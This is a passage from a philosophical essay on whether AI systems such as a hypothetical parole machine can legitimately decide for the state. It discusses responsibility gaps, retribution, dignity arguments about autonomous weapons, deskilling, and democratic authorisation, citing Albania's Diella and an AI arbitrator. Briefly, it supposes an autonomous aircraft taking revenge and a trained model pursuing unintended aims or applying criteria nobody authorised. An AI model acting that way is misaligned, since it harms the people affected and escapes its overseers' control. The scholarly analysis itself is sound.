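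The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that moves us as a person's suffering does. Friction in a robot's gears would not count, nor would being unable to go online to play chess. If the aircraft was punished and later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A machine like that would be a moral person, so an army that sent it to war would still be risking the loss of a soldier. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, likewise think it pointless to hold something responsible if people's reactions can't affect it. They add that the ability to feel isn't enough, since nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

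Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to hold responsible. He therefore concludes that using these weapons is unfair, either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thinks we owe even an enemy enough respect that someone accepts responsibility for killing him. He grants that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons for which this is typical.

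Sparrow's argument depends on a strong kind of autonomy. His aircraft has aims of its own, and he allows that it might bomb the soldiers in revenge for destroyed robot comrades. The parole machine is autonomous only in that no official judges the individual case. If it pursues the ministry's aims but sometimes does so badly, it has more in common with artillery than with the aircraft, and the officials who deployed it are responsible for its errors. The comparison with artillery is imperfect because developers sometimes find that a trained model pursues aims they never intended. But a ministry that knew of this danger and used the machine anyway would be responsible for taking the risk.

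### The retribution gap

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* separates compensation from blame. A person injured by a robot may be unable to win a negligence claim, because many legal tests require that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. Legislators can solve this by making owners liable without fault or by paying victims from an insurance fund. Retribution is harder to achieve, because it requires a person who intended the harm, was recklessly indifferent to it or was grossly negligent.

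John Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment, and that robots will increasingly cause such harm. Neither the robots nor their makers will usually deserve punishment for it, so the desire for retribution will go unsatisfied. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they fit the punishment to how blameworthy the person was. People may also direct their anger at the wrong target. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at another company's vans and slashed their tires, some of them apparently in retaliation.

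Danaher is pointing out a mismatch between what people want and what theories of punishment permit, not objecting to robots. How much the mismatch matters for parole depends on how often human boards do anything that deserves punishment. Suppose that 20 of the board's 1,000 wrong decisions each year come from malice or gross carelessness, and the other 980 are honest mistakes about difficult cases, for which nobody deserves punishment. The machine would leave a retribution gap only when it did something that would have been culpable in a person, such as marking down members of one religion, even though everyone who built, tested and ran it had taken proper care. There might be very few such cases among its 700 errors, although a hidden bias against one group could produce many of them at once.

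### Officials with something to lose

Punishment also gives people a reason to behave well in the future. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that public institutions depend on this. A bureaucracy has to carry out the law through people with their own interests and moral convictions, so it uses rewards and penalties to keep them to their task. These work because people care about their freedom, income and rank, and nobody can remove that concern. Officials who follow the rules carry little or no blame for the results, so the system can work without a culprit for every mistake, as long as officials would lose something by breaking the rules.

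Developers can build an AI system that responds to incentives, but they, an operator or an intruder can just as easily stop it responding by changing its instructions or deleting the memories that made it avoid a penalty. Philosophers have proposed monitoring, disconnecting or deleting machines that misbehave. Schmitz and Bryson say that this no more holds the machine responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible. They use the term *ethics sink* for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people have assigned it to something that can't bear it.

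Designers can also assign penalties to a system's actions. In the earlier example of a system that never breaks a prohibition, a penalty of 11 points was enough to outweigh any benefit. But Sifakis, a computer scientist, points out in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that even an extremely high penalty for killing someone does not make a machine experience the consequences as a person would. The penalty affects what the system chooses, but nothing bad happens to the system if it chooses wrongly. Sifakis thinks people trust human professionals partly because those professionals could lose their reputation and freedom. He would keep moral and legal responsibility with the people and organizations that develop and use the machine.

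A machine that does what the law requires may not need to have anything at stake. Penalties are an indirect way to control people, whose motives nobody can edit. The ministry can correct the parole machine directly, which seems to give it more control over the machine than it has over the parole board.

But the wrong people can correct the machine too. A minister who wanted fewer releases before an election would have to persuade, threaten or replace the members of a human board, and one of them might refuse or go to a newspaper, whereas he could have the machine changed overnight. Schmitz and Bryson argue that the variety of moral outlooks among officials helps to keep a state stable, and they doubt that any digital system could replace that variety. This seems to me a better argument than the one about suffering, because it identifies something that could go wrong with the decisions. Legislators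 could also partly address it, for example by requiring a public vote and a permanent record whenever anyone changes how the machine decides.

Schmitz and Bryson would allow AI in government where there are clear human lines of accountability, where people can verify that the system is working correctly, and where it doesn't weaken an institution's ability to carry out the law or provide long-term stability. Verification would be the hardest condition for the parole machine to meet, because officials can't check its refusals against later events. Schmitz and Bryson say that nobody can legitimately take credit or blame for outputs unless they can check them, at least within some range of certainty.

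### Volunteers, crowds and welcome gaps

If nobody is responsible for a machine's mistakes, a person might volunteer to be. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that the holder of a prestigious office agree in advance to answer for what a machine does, as a condition of holding the office. Politicians sometimes accept responsibility in a similar way. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, although the official inquiry later declined to blame the government for the invasion.

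Consent makes it less unfair to impose a burden on the officeholder, which deals with part of Sparrow's dilemma. But it doesn't make the officeholder guilty of anything, so people who want to see a wrongdoer punished would still be disappointed. In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejected the idea of volunteering for blame and punishment, and defended the more modest idea that people can make themselves *answerable* for harm that an AI system causes, even after it has happened. This fits parole well, because a prisoner the machine has wrongly refused probably needs an explanation and a new hearing more than a minister's resignation. But the minister's promise to answer does her little good if he can't find out why the machine refused her.

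Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm to be responsible for that harm. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of technology.

Lauwaert and Oimann also think that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, which they distinguish from two similar problems. One is not knowing who is to blame. Someone who steps in chewing gum may never find out who dropped it, but somebody did and is to blame. The other is having many people involved. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Many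 of the parole machine's errors could likewise involve several people. For example, a clerk might enter another man's conviction in a prisoner's file, after the supplier had trained the model on outdated records and the ministry had skipped a test to save money. Investigators would find it difficult to sort out so many people's responsibility, but that is different from nobody being responsible.

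Sometimes even a thorough investigation will leave no one to blame, because everyone took proper care and the machine still got it wrong. Lauwaert and Oimann think that such a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. Danaher went further in 2022 and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because important moral considerations conflict and every option sacrifices one of them. People cope by deceiving themselves, passing the choice to someone else or living with the guilt, and a machine could make the choice so that no one has to carry that burden. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be grateful. In the parole case, though, the relief would go to the board members, and the prisoner would gain only if the machine also decided better.

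### Fewer wrong decisions or more redress

Even if Sparrow's argument succeeds, it leaves open how much extra harm people should accept in order to have someone responsible for it. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) asks whether we should prefer a world with more harm, where victims have redress against those who wronged them, to one with less harm and nobody to hold to account. She thinks that righting wrongs has value of its own, so redress should decide the matter when other things are equal. Otherwise, she thinks preventing rights violations should come first, and that it would be "fetishistic" to prefer harms that involve a wrongdoer just to give the duty to repair them a firmer basis. She does not settle how much weight redress should have against preventing such violations, and expects it to vary from case to case.

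The most favorable assumption for the board is that everyone it wrongs can get redress and nobody the machine wrongs can. The choice is then between 1,000 wrong decisions with redress and 700 without. If all the wrong decisions are equally bad, the board leaves less harm than the machine when redress undoes more than 30% of the harm the board causes. It is unclear whether money and an apology could undo that much of the harm to someone who has lost a year of her life.

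The choice is less stark because, as Eggert notes, a duty to compensate can rest on having caused the harm or benefited from it, without moral responsibility. American federal law provides up to $50,000 for each year an innocent person spends in federal prison after a wrongful conviction, or $100,000 if the sentence was death, and the victim doesn't have to prove that any official was at fault. The state could compensate the machine's victims on similar terms. The board's only remaining advantage would be redress that requires a wrongdoer, such as a sincere apology or a punishment, and this would have to undo more than 30% of the harm that remained after compensation. The board would also have to provide this redress in all 1,000 cases, although most of its mistakes are honest ones that nobody deserves punishment for.

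### Judges whom nobody can sue

In 1971 a mother in Indiana asked a judge, Harold Stump, to approve the sterilization of her 15-year-old daughter. He approved it without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to represent the girl. She went into hospital believing that doctors would remove her appendix, and did not find out what they had done until she had married and tried to have children. She sued, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune because approving the petition was a judicial act and he had not acted in the clear absence of all jurisdiction.

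Parole officials can have similar protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that shielded them from claims over their release decisions. The family of a 15-year-old girl had sued after a man murdered her five months into his parole.

The usual defense of judicial immunity is that judges who feared lawsuits would rule to protect themselves. Legislators and courts have therefore deliberately removed some of the consequences that a decider ought to bear under this condition. The worry is reasonable. In 2018 California voters recalled Aaron Persky, a judge who had sentenced a Stanford student to six months in jail for sexual assault. The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso found that other judges in the state gave harsher sentences soon after the campaign against him began, so the defendants in those cases would have been better off with judges who had less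 reason to fear removal.

Immunity from lawsuits doesn't protect judges from prosecution for corruption. Mark Ciavarella, a Pennsylvania judge who took money from people behind a private detention center and sent children there, received a 28-year prison sentence in 2011. The parole machine can't be imprisoned, but it can't be bribed either, and a court can imprison the people who maintain it if they take bribes. The comparison is harder for honest mistakes, for which human judges still face appeal, removal, damage to their reputation and their own conscience.

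A prisoner could appeal the machine's decision as easily as the board's. A successful appeal corrects the mistake without much affecting whoever made it, since a human judge usually suffers little more than embarrassment when a higher court reverses her. The appeal would have to go to someone other than a copy of the same model, which would probably repeat the error.

An AI system would be far easier to remove than a judge. The US Senate had removed only eight federal judges by 2025, whereas a ministry could withdraw a faulty model in an afternoon and reopen every case it had decided. The model would lose nothing, but the public would still get the protection that removal is meant to provide. The ministry might be slow to act, though, if it had dismissed the board that used to hear the cases and had nobody else to hold 10,000 hearings.

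A supplier that could lose contracts in 30 countries has a strong reason to protect its reputation by preventing scandals, perhaps stronger than a board member's concern for what her colleagues think. But it also has a reason to hide mistakes, and it can retire a discredited model and sell the next one under another name.

Conscience is the hardest to replace, because it can work when nobody else knows about the mistake. A board member who realizes at home that she confused two prisoners' files may go back the next morning and ask for a new hearing. A machine doesn't worry about its past decisions, but its operators could have it re-examine old refusals every night, and it would then recheck far more files than any troubled official has. It might still miss mistakes that come from its own way of judging, but people's consciences have the same weakness. A bigoted board member can refuse the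 same kind of prisoner for 20 years without feeling guilty.

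## What a human decision gives the person judged and the person judging

People who worry about a decider with nothing to lose mostly worry that it will decide wrongly. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a correct decision can also wrong someone. Suppose an AI parole system refuses a prisoner whom any good board would have refused. In Susienka's view, the prisoner has still lost something, because the decision wasn't made by anyone who understood what another year in prison would mean for her.

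### Recognition respect

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's qualities, such as honesty or skill at tennis, and people can lose it by behaving badly. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, and nobody has to earn it. A parole board may think very little of a man who robbed pensioners, but it would fail to show him recognition respect if it kept him in prison because the prison laundry needed workers.

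By that definition alone, a machine might do fairly well, since its designers could make it give great weight to each prisoner's liberty. But Susienka also requires someone to *bear the moral weight* of the decision, which means endorsing this judgment for this person while knowing what it will do to that person's life. An official who reads out the machine's answer without endorsing it does not bear that weight. Neither do the members of an organization who share a decision so widely that none of them feels responsible for it. Susienka thinks judgments of this kind should weigh on the people who make them, even when the judgments are right.

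She says AI systems can't bear this weight because they lack self-consciousness, emotions and *shared vulnerability* with humans. A judge and a prisoner can both fall ill, lose a parent or spend a night in fear, which gives the judge a basis for compassion. Human judges can meet this condition more easily than the condition of role-reversibility. For example, a judge who can't legally be deported can still know what it is like to live far from her children.

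Susienka also complains that AI systems judge people by what is likely for others who resemble them. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but that can't be right, because doctors use survival rates to estimate a patient's chances. Her complaint is stronger against a risk score that uses a prisoner's postcode than against a language model that takes into account the prisoner's whole file, including the fact that she once turned down a chance to escape. The model learned to judge such details from other people's cases, as the board did.

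### Duties that come with a role

Susienka confines her argument to high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person affected. For example, a doctor owes care to her own patients, and a judge owes justice and respect to her defendants. Susienka also includes the duties citizens have to one another. She sets aside weapons and self-driving cars, because their decisions are often made too fast for anyone to step in and the parties usually have no such relationship.

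The loss she describes is that the judge has stopped doing something owed to the defendant. This differs from a responsibility gap because everyone knows whose job it was to decide, and the loss can occur even when nothing has gone wrong.

A hospital can't escape its duty of care by dismissing its doctors, so it seems too easy for a ministry to reply that its duty to prisoners belongs to the parole board members' role and ends if it abolishes the board. But if the state owed prisoners a human decision before it created a board, the duty can't come from that role. Susienka's best answer is probably that citizens are keeping the prisoner locked up and owe her someone who will take up that decision on their behalf.

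She also thinks the duty might stay with people even if machines could bear the weight, because machines would still lack the obligations that people have to one another. Her condition would then be harder for future machines to meet than a test of ability alone.

### How much recognition is worth

Two prisoners could receive identical letters refusing parole for reasons that are true in both cases, after a board member lay awake over one decision and an AI system made the other. Neither prisoner could tell whether a person or the system had decided her case.

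People do care about differences of this kind. In 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, the US secretary of defense, admitted that a machine had been signing his condolence letters to the families of soldiers killed in action. Some relatives were angry, although the wording would have been the same if he had signed the letters himself. He promised to sign them from then on. But a condolence letter has hardly any purpose apart from recognition, whereas a parole decision also determines whether someone stays in prison. The episode supports Susienka's claim that recognition matters, but it does not show how much.

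A rough way to measure what a human decision is worth to prisoners is to ask how much extra time they would serve to get one. If each of the 300 mistakes that the machine avoids would have kept someone in prison for an extra year, the average prisoner would serve 3% of a year, or about 11 days, less by going before the machine. The actual difference would be smaller, because some of the board's mistakes are wrongful releases. Some prisoners would serve 11 extra days to have a person hear them, and others would choose the machine.

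Susienka doesn't want to stop people in the second group from choosing AI judges, for example because human judges have repeatedly treated them with bias. She also accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option, as long as people are honest about the loss. This suggests that recognition is owed to the prisoner, who can waive it. A rule that required a human hearing for everyone would need some other justification.

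*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) warns against giving such preferences too much weight. Civilians in a war zone may say they would rather face autonomous weapons than badly trained and racist 19-year-old soldiers. Sparrow thinks their consent is in many ways coerced, because the attacking army has given them only two options, both of which put their lives at risk. A prisoner who picks the machine because the board is bigoted is in a similar position, since the state could have given her a better board. This objection is weaker if the board is already as good as the state can make it and still gets more cases wrong than the machine.

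### Death by algorithm

Opponents of autonomous weapons make a related argument about the people those weapons would target. Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* that the laws of war implicitly require human judgment, because they tell soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains Asaro's reasoning that such rules need interpretation, unlike the rules of chess, and that justice requires a person to consider the evidence before anyone is killed.

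In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argues that machines should not choose targets, even if they could do so properly and would save lives. He argues that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object to destroy, and that the target cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity. He admits that people under attack often have no real chance of doing so now, but says the hope has never disappeared completely. In December 1943, for example, the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could lawfully have shot it down.

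Heyns thinks the same about courts. He believes people would still think computers cannot dispense justice, even if lawyers couldn't tell a computer's rulings from a judge's. He compares programming a weapon to passing a mandatory death penalty, because in both cases someone decides in advance and in the abstract who is to die. According to the Red Cross blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), some governments have taken up his reasoning in treaty talks.

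But Heyns would accept a less demanding remedy. He can foresee cases in which humans keep meaningful control just by programming the weapon and having a real opportunity to override it. An operator could then watch a strike on a screen, see no reason to interfere and never think about the person it kills. That might satisfy Heyns, but nobody would have borne the moral weight in Susienka's sense.

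Sparrow traces the unease about such weapons to Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever people do to someone intentionally, even in war, they must aim at him as a subject. When a weapon chooses its own target, nobody relates to the person it kills in that way. But Sparrow notes that this treats the robot as the killer, when one might equally see it as a tool that one person uses to kill another. The parole machine raises the same question. If it is the ministry's tool, any failure to respect a prisoner is the ministry's rather than the machine's.

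### Too many kinds of dignity

Critics of the dignity argument often begin by questioning the word "dignity". Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls dignity an open concept that lets even fierce opponents express agreement. According to Sharkey, Birnbacher would tie it to a short list of individual rights, including rights against severe humiliation and against being used merely as a means. Autonomous weapons could violate these rights by making civilians live in dread, but so could missiles and remote-controlled drones.

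Sharkey wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but she doesn't think dignity is the best argument for one. The word can mean a worth that every human being has and nobody can take away, a person's social standing, or the bearing of someone like Nelson Mandela under hardship. So people can say both that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity and that the prisoners never lost it. She adds that if dignity rules out weapons that cause extreme suffering, it also rules out chemical weapons and, on a stricter view, all war. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* states the same difficulty more precisely: opponents have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that always offends dignity.

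Dignity can also be a reason to prefer autonomous weapons. Koch points out in *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and in misery, so a more accurate autonomous weapon might be preferable.

In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) rejects nearly all of the dignity arguments. Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty argues that whoever takes a life must truly understand its value. Zając replies that only a tiny fraction of the soldiers who fought well in just causes can have had this understanding, and that nobody could check whether they did. He argues that enemies have a right to certain treatment, such as safety once they surrender, but no right to be thought of in a certain way. He also says that the personal relationship Sparrow has in mind is missing from almost every form of modern combat.

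Zając thinks only one argument survives, that machines would show no mercy, and he finds it too weak to support a ban. When Confederate troops were fleeing Richmond in 1865, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant could not bring himself to turn his artillery on them. Some of those units fought his men desperately the following week. Grant's mercy put his own soldiers at risk, and Zając expects mercy by lower-ranking soldiers, who know less about the wider battle, to do more harm than good on average. A parole board that shows mercy can likewise put other people in danger.

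These criticisms weaken the argument about weapons more than they weaken Susienka's. She deliberately keeps her concept of dignity broad, which invites Sharkey's complaint, but she could drop the word and still say exactly what is missing, namely a person who takes up the decision. Comparing machines with bombs doesn't refute her either. A bomb recognizes nobody, but a person chooses its target and may have thought hard about the people below. A better comparison is with a bored clerk who has the power to decide and gives no thought to the person in front of him.

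### Whether human failure cancels the duty

Clerks are often bored by the cases they handle. If ten parole board members sat alone and divided the 10,000 hearings equally, each would decide 1,000 cases a year, or four or five every working day, and few people could bear the moral weight of every one.

Even so, prisoners may still have a claim to recognition, just as patients have a right to care even though many doctors neglect them. Sparrow makes this point about the claim that robots need only do better than soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot defend himself by showing that others usually kill three. People who fail to meet such a duty breach it, because they could have complied. A negligent board should be given fewer cases or better members.

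Still, how often the board fails affects what prisoners would lose if a machine replaced it. Suppose board members give real consideration to 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions and process the rest like the bored clerk. Switching to the machine would avoid 300 wrong decisions, but 2,000 people would lose the recognition they would have had. The other 8,000 would lose only the chance that the board might improve. That chance is worth something because, as Heyns says of soldiers, some humans lack the relevant qualities, but machines by their nature always lack them. It is worth much less if the state has been promising to improve the board for 20 years.

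Zając's objection, that nobody can demand a particular state of mind, is harder to answer. The US Supreme Court dealt with a version of this problem in 1936, when livestock traders complained that the secretary of agriculture had set their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The court held that "the one who decides must hear", although subordinates may gather and sift the evidence. When the dispute came back in 1941, the court said that courts should not probe the secretary's mental processes, just as they would not probe a judge's.

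The law can require a decider to consider the evidence, but it does little to establish whether the decider felt the gravity of the case. This is a problem for anyone who wants to justify a ban on AI decisions by appealing to the value of human recognition. Legislators can demand that someone read the whole file, listen to the prisoner and answer the prisoner's arguments, and a machine may come to do much of this well. Only a human can also understand what prison means and feel some of the burden of imposing it. But nobody can check whether a particular board member did either, so a human hearing gives the prisoner a chance of recognition without guaranteeing it.

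### What people lose when they stop judging

Susienka thinks that handing decisions to machines also harms the people who used to make them. She borrows the philosopher John Dewey's idea that citizens need a sense of *effective responsibility*, a feeling that their contributions affect how their society runs. People who leave hard decisions to machines may come to feel detached from what their institutions do.

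She adds that when people apply a law, they can keep asking whether it is a good one. A board member who has to refuse one dying prisoner after another may start to think the rule is cruel and tell the legislature. A machine could apply the same rule 1,000 times, and its operators would see only that it was working correctly. They could publish figures on whom it refuses, but someone would have to read them and care about the people refused.

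Heyns similarly thinks that people who use autonomous weapons in war lose the chance to act as moral agents in what others do in their name, and that a society that leaves the killing to machines will have less reason to avoid wars. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous violence dehumanizes the people who use it as well as its targets, because it amplifies the ways authorization and routine already erode moral restraint.

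The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman describe the loss using Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to judge well what a particular situation calls for. People acquire it by practice. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) summarizes their argument that AI threatens this ability by gradually taking over everyday judgments, such as whom to hire and who should get a loan. For an Aristotelian, this would be a loss even if the machines judged perfectly, because exercising practical wisdom is part of living well and not just a way to get good results.

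For parole, this is a weak reason to keep the board. Very few people sit on one, and the members would still have families, friends and colleagues to practice their judgment on. It would also be hard to tell a wrongly refused prisoner that she is in prison partly so that officials can maintain their judgment. The argument is more persuasive if machines take over thousands of kinds of decision at once, or if officials' skill also protects prisoners. Somebody has to set the standards the machine applies and notice when it goes wrong, and people who have never decided a parole case may do both badly.

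### Whether responsibility keeps people judging

Jinglong Yang, writing in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that artificial moral agents could strengthen practical wisdom. He thinks machines without consciousness cannot be responsible for what they do, because seeing what matters morally requires emotions such as fear, pity and shame. Since people therefore cannot pass their responsibility to machines, they have a strong incentive to keep thinking for themselves.

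Yang builds on Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku's distinction between heeding a machine, which means considering its opinion carefully, and deferring to it, which means giving up one's own judgment. He thinks people who heed a machine can become wiser. For example, a hospital committee that allocates organs could leave the medical records and survival estimates to the machine and spend its own time deciding how to weigh length of life against quality. When the committee and the machine disagreed, the members would have to work out which was mistaken.

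This argument supports using machines as advisers, and Yang doesn't want them to decide independently, partly because errors accumulate. A machine that gets each judgment right 95% of the time will get five in a row right about 77% of the time, and ten in a row less than 60%. But the same arithmetic applies to people, and the parole machine's 7% error rate already covers the whole decision, however many steps it takes.

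Yang's account of incentives is also doubtful. A board member who releases a man against the machine's advice will face hard questions if the man kills someone. If she had followed the advice, she could have cited it in her defense. Being responsible may therefore make her defer more. Yang acknowledges that people often choose the easy option against their better judgment, such as watching television when they come home tired, even though a walk would do them more good. He expects people to stay active in moral decisions because the stakes are high, but parole officials whom the law protects from lawsuits may have little at stake themselves.

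Experiments are needed to find out whether people would keep judging. Yang reports none, though Susienka cites some on how strongly AI recommendations influence people. Researchers have measured some effects of AI help on related skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in about 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. In a 2023 study that Susienka cites, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had volunteers classify medical images with help from a biased AI system, and the volunteers kept making its mistakes after the help stopped.

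Researchers can count missed growths, but moral skill is harder to measure. A ministry could use the test that exposes unstable verdicts in language models. Before introducing the machine as an adviser, it could give board members old parole files with the same facts told from two points of view, and count how often the retelling changed their decision. Two years later, it could repeat the test with different files and without the machine's help. If the members had become easier to sway, the ministry would have a reason to make them decide some cases unaided, much as airlines have pilots practice flying by hand.

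## Whether people can authorise a machine to decide

Suppose the legislature debates the parole machine for a year, publishes its error rates and votes to adopt it. Supporters could then argue that the people have chosen the machine, even if it lacks understanding or compassion. This argument relies on the last of the five candidate conditions, that the right to decide comes from the people under the decider's power. A machine might meet that condition without any inner life, since it is people who authorize it.

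### Knowing better and being in charge

Political philosophers disagree about why anybody's vote should matter. Instrumentalists judge a way of distributing power by its results. Richard Arneson thinks that nobody has a right to political power except as a means to just outcomes, so if a committee of experts would reliably govern more justly than the voters, the committee should govern. Proceduralists think that how people reach a decision matters apart from how good the decision is. Thomas Christiano argues that when citizens disagree about justice, a society publicly treats them as equals by giving each of them an equal say.

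David Estlund takes a position between the two in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims: political questions have better and worse answers, some people know the better answers, and those people should therefore rule. He accepts the first two but denies that the third follows. Knowing better than his neighbours what they ought to do doesn't by itself give a man authority over them. Likewise, the ministry can prove that the parole machine makes fewer mistakes without showing why the machine should be in charge.

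Estlund's own test requires power over people to have a justification that every *qualified* point of view could accept, roughly every view that isn't crazy or vicious. Rule by experts fails this test because qualified people can disagree about who the experts are. Highly educated rulers might share prejudices that nobody has noticed yet. A citizen could have the same doubt about the machine. They might accept that it predicts reoffending well but doubt that anyone has measured how well it judges remorse.

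Estlund still thinks results matter. If fairness were all that mattered, citizens could settle every question by tossing a coin, which gives each side an equal chance. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance, much as people respect a jury's verdict partly because trials tend to find out the truth. So his theory rules out a ministry installing the parole machine merely because it performs better, but it doesn't rule out the machine itself. If an elected legislature chose the machine, people could at least say who gave it the authority to decide.

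Estlund also argues that people can be under an authority they have refused to accept, if they were wrong to refuse. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells the passengers to help the injured. A passenger who won't take orders from her is still bound by them, because he should have agreed. Supporters of the machine could make the same argument about citizens who insist on a board that makes 300 more mistakes a year: they are wrong to refuse the machine, so their refusal doesn't count. But the passenger has no decent alternative, because people are bleeding and nobody else is organising help. Citizens already have a working parole board, and those who prefer it may be unwise without doing anything wrong.

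### Knowing what one has authorized

John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm. He thinks a public procedure must not only produce good results but also give the people it affects some chance to take part in it and understand it. Algorithms threaten this in two ways. People may not know what data officials collect about them, and even if officials publish everything, nobody may be able to follow how the system gets from the data to a decision. Danaher concentrates on the second problem because a law can forbid the secrecy that causes the first.

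Danaher considers two responses and doubts that either will work. Governments could keep such systems out of public decisions, but they would lose whatever the systems do better. They could also accept the systems and add safeguards, such as having people review the output or giving citizens better tools for understanding it. But the reviewers may not understand the system either, and the tools may be just as hard to follow. Danaher was writing before language models could produce fluent explanations of their decisions. A prisoner can now get a clear explanation from the machine, but she can't tell whether it describes what decided her case.

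In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can establish that those who hold it are using it properly and have the authority to do so. Anyone who exercises power through an algorithm therefore owes an explanation to the public as well as to the person affected. A prisoner wants to know why she has to stay in prison, while the public needs to know whether the machine is applying the standards that the public's representatives adopted.

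A vote authorises a machine to decide only on the terms that were approved. Suppose the legislature authorises the machine to weigh prisoners' risk, remorse and conduct, but the trained model also marks down those whose letters contain spelling mistakes. The machine is then exceeding its authority, because nobody voted for that criterion. If nobody can detect this, the statute gives the public much less control than it appears to.

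People do give power to institutions whose reasoning they can't follow. Few voters could check a central bank's economic models, but some economists outside the bank can, and they publish their criticisms. Lazar requires only that enough competent people can examine the parole machine independently and tell other citizens what they find. They could partly do this with current AI models by altering one detail in a file and seeing how the decision changes.

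### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a program called Diella would become minister for public procurement and make tenders free of corruption. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania's information society agency first built Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government later raised it to ministerial rank. Choosing the cheapest qualified bid for a road is a binding decision, though it involves little moral judgment, and the appointment looked like a test of whether a state can give public office to a machine.

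Legally, it was less than that. Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible to serve in parliament. The president's decree on the new cabinet got around this by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Parliament then approved the government and its program with 82 votes out of 140, while the opposition refused to take part. Members did not vote separately on Diella.

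People also kept the power to sign and to overrule. Under the procurement law in force when Diella took office, the ministry or town making the purchase awarded the contract, and losing bidders could complain to a Public Procurement Commission. As the person responsible for Diella, Rama could change how it worked or switch it off, so bidders still had to trust Albanian officials.

The weakness of that arrangement was in the news by Diella's first anniversary, when prosecutors were investigating the agency that developed the system over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern the agency and are not evidence that Diella itself favored anybody. A week later Rama defended the project before the UN General Assembly, saying his government had created Diella to make public services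 more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

A vote for a whole government is weak evidence that anyone meant to authorize one of its machines. People who voted for Rama's party because of its foreign policy got Diella as well. To authorize the parole machine properly, legislators would have to vote on it separately and specify what it may decide and who may alter it. If they didn't specify who may alter it, its authority would in practice belong to whichever official had the access to change it.

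### Consent by contract

A contract seems a better source of authority than a vote, because it binds only the people who sign it. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private disputes, relies on contracts to give its AI arbitrator authority. It launched the system in November 2025 for construction disputes that two parties argue entirely on paper, and both parties must agree to use it. According to *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties first submit their claims and evidence and check that the system has summarized them accurately. The system then analyzes the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, which the parties never see, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

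The name "AI arbitrator" is misleading, because the system is not autonomous. A person signs every award and can overrule the machine on any point. This human review matters more than it would in a lower court, because American judges can set aside an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, and not for an ordinary mistake about the law. If the machine misreads the contract and the arbitrator fails to notice, the losing builder usually has no further recourse.

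As of March 2026, the AI arbitrator had not produced an award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides must consent to using it. People already in a dispute tend to distrust any procedure the other side likes.

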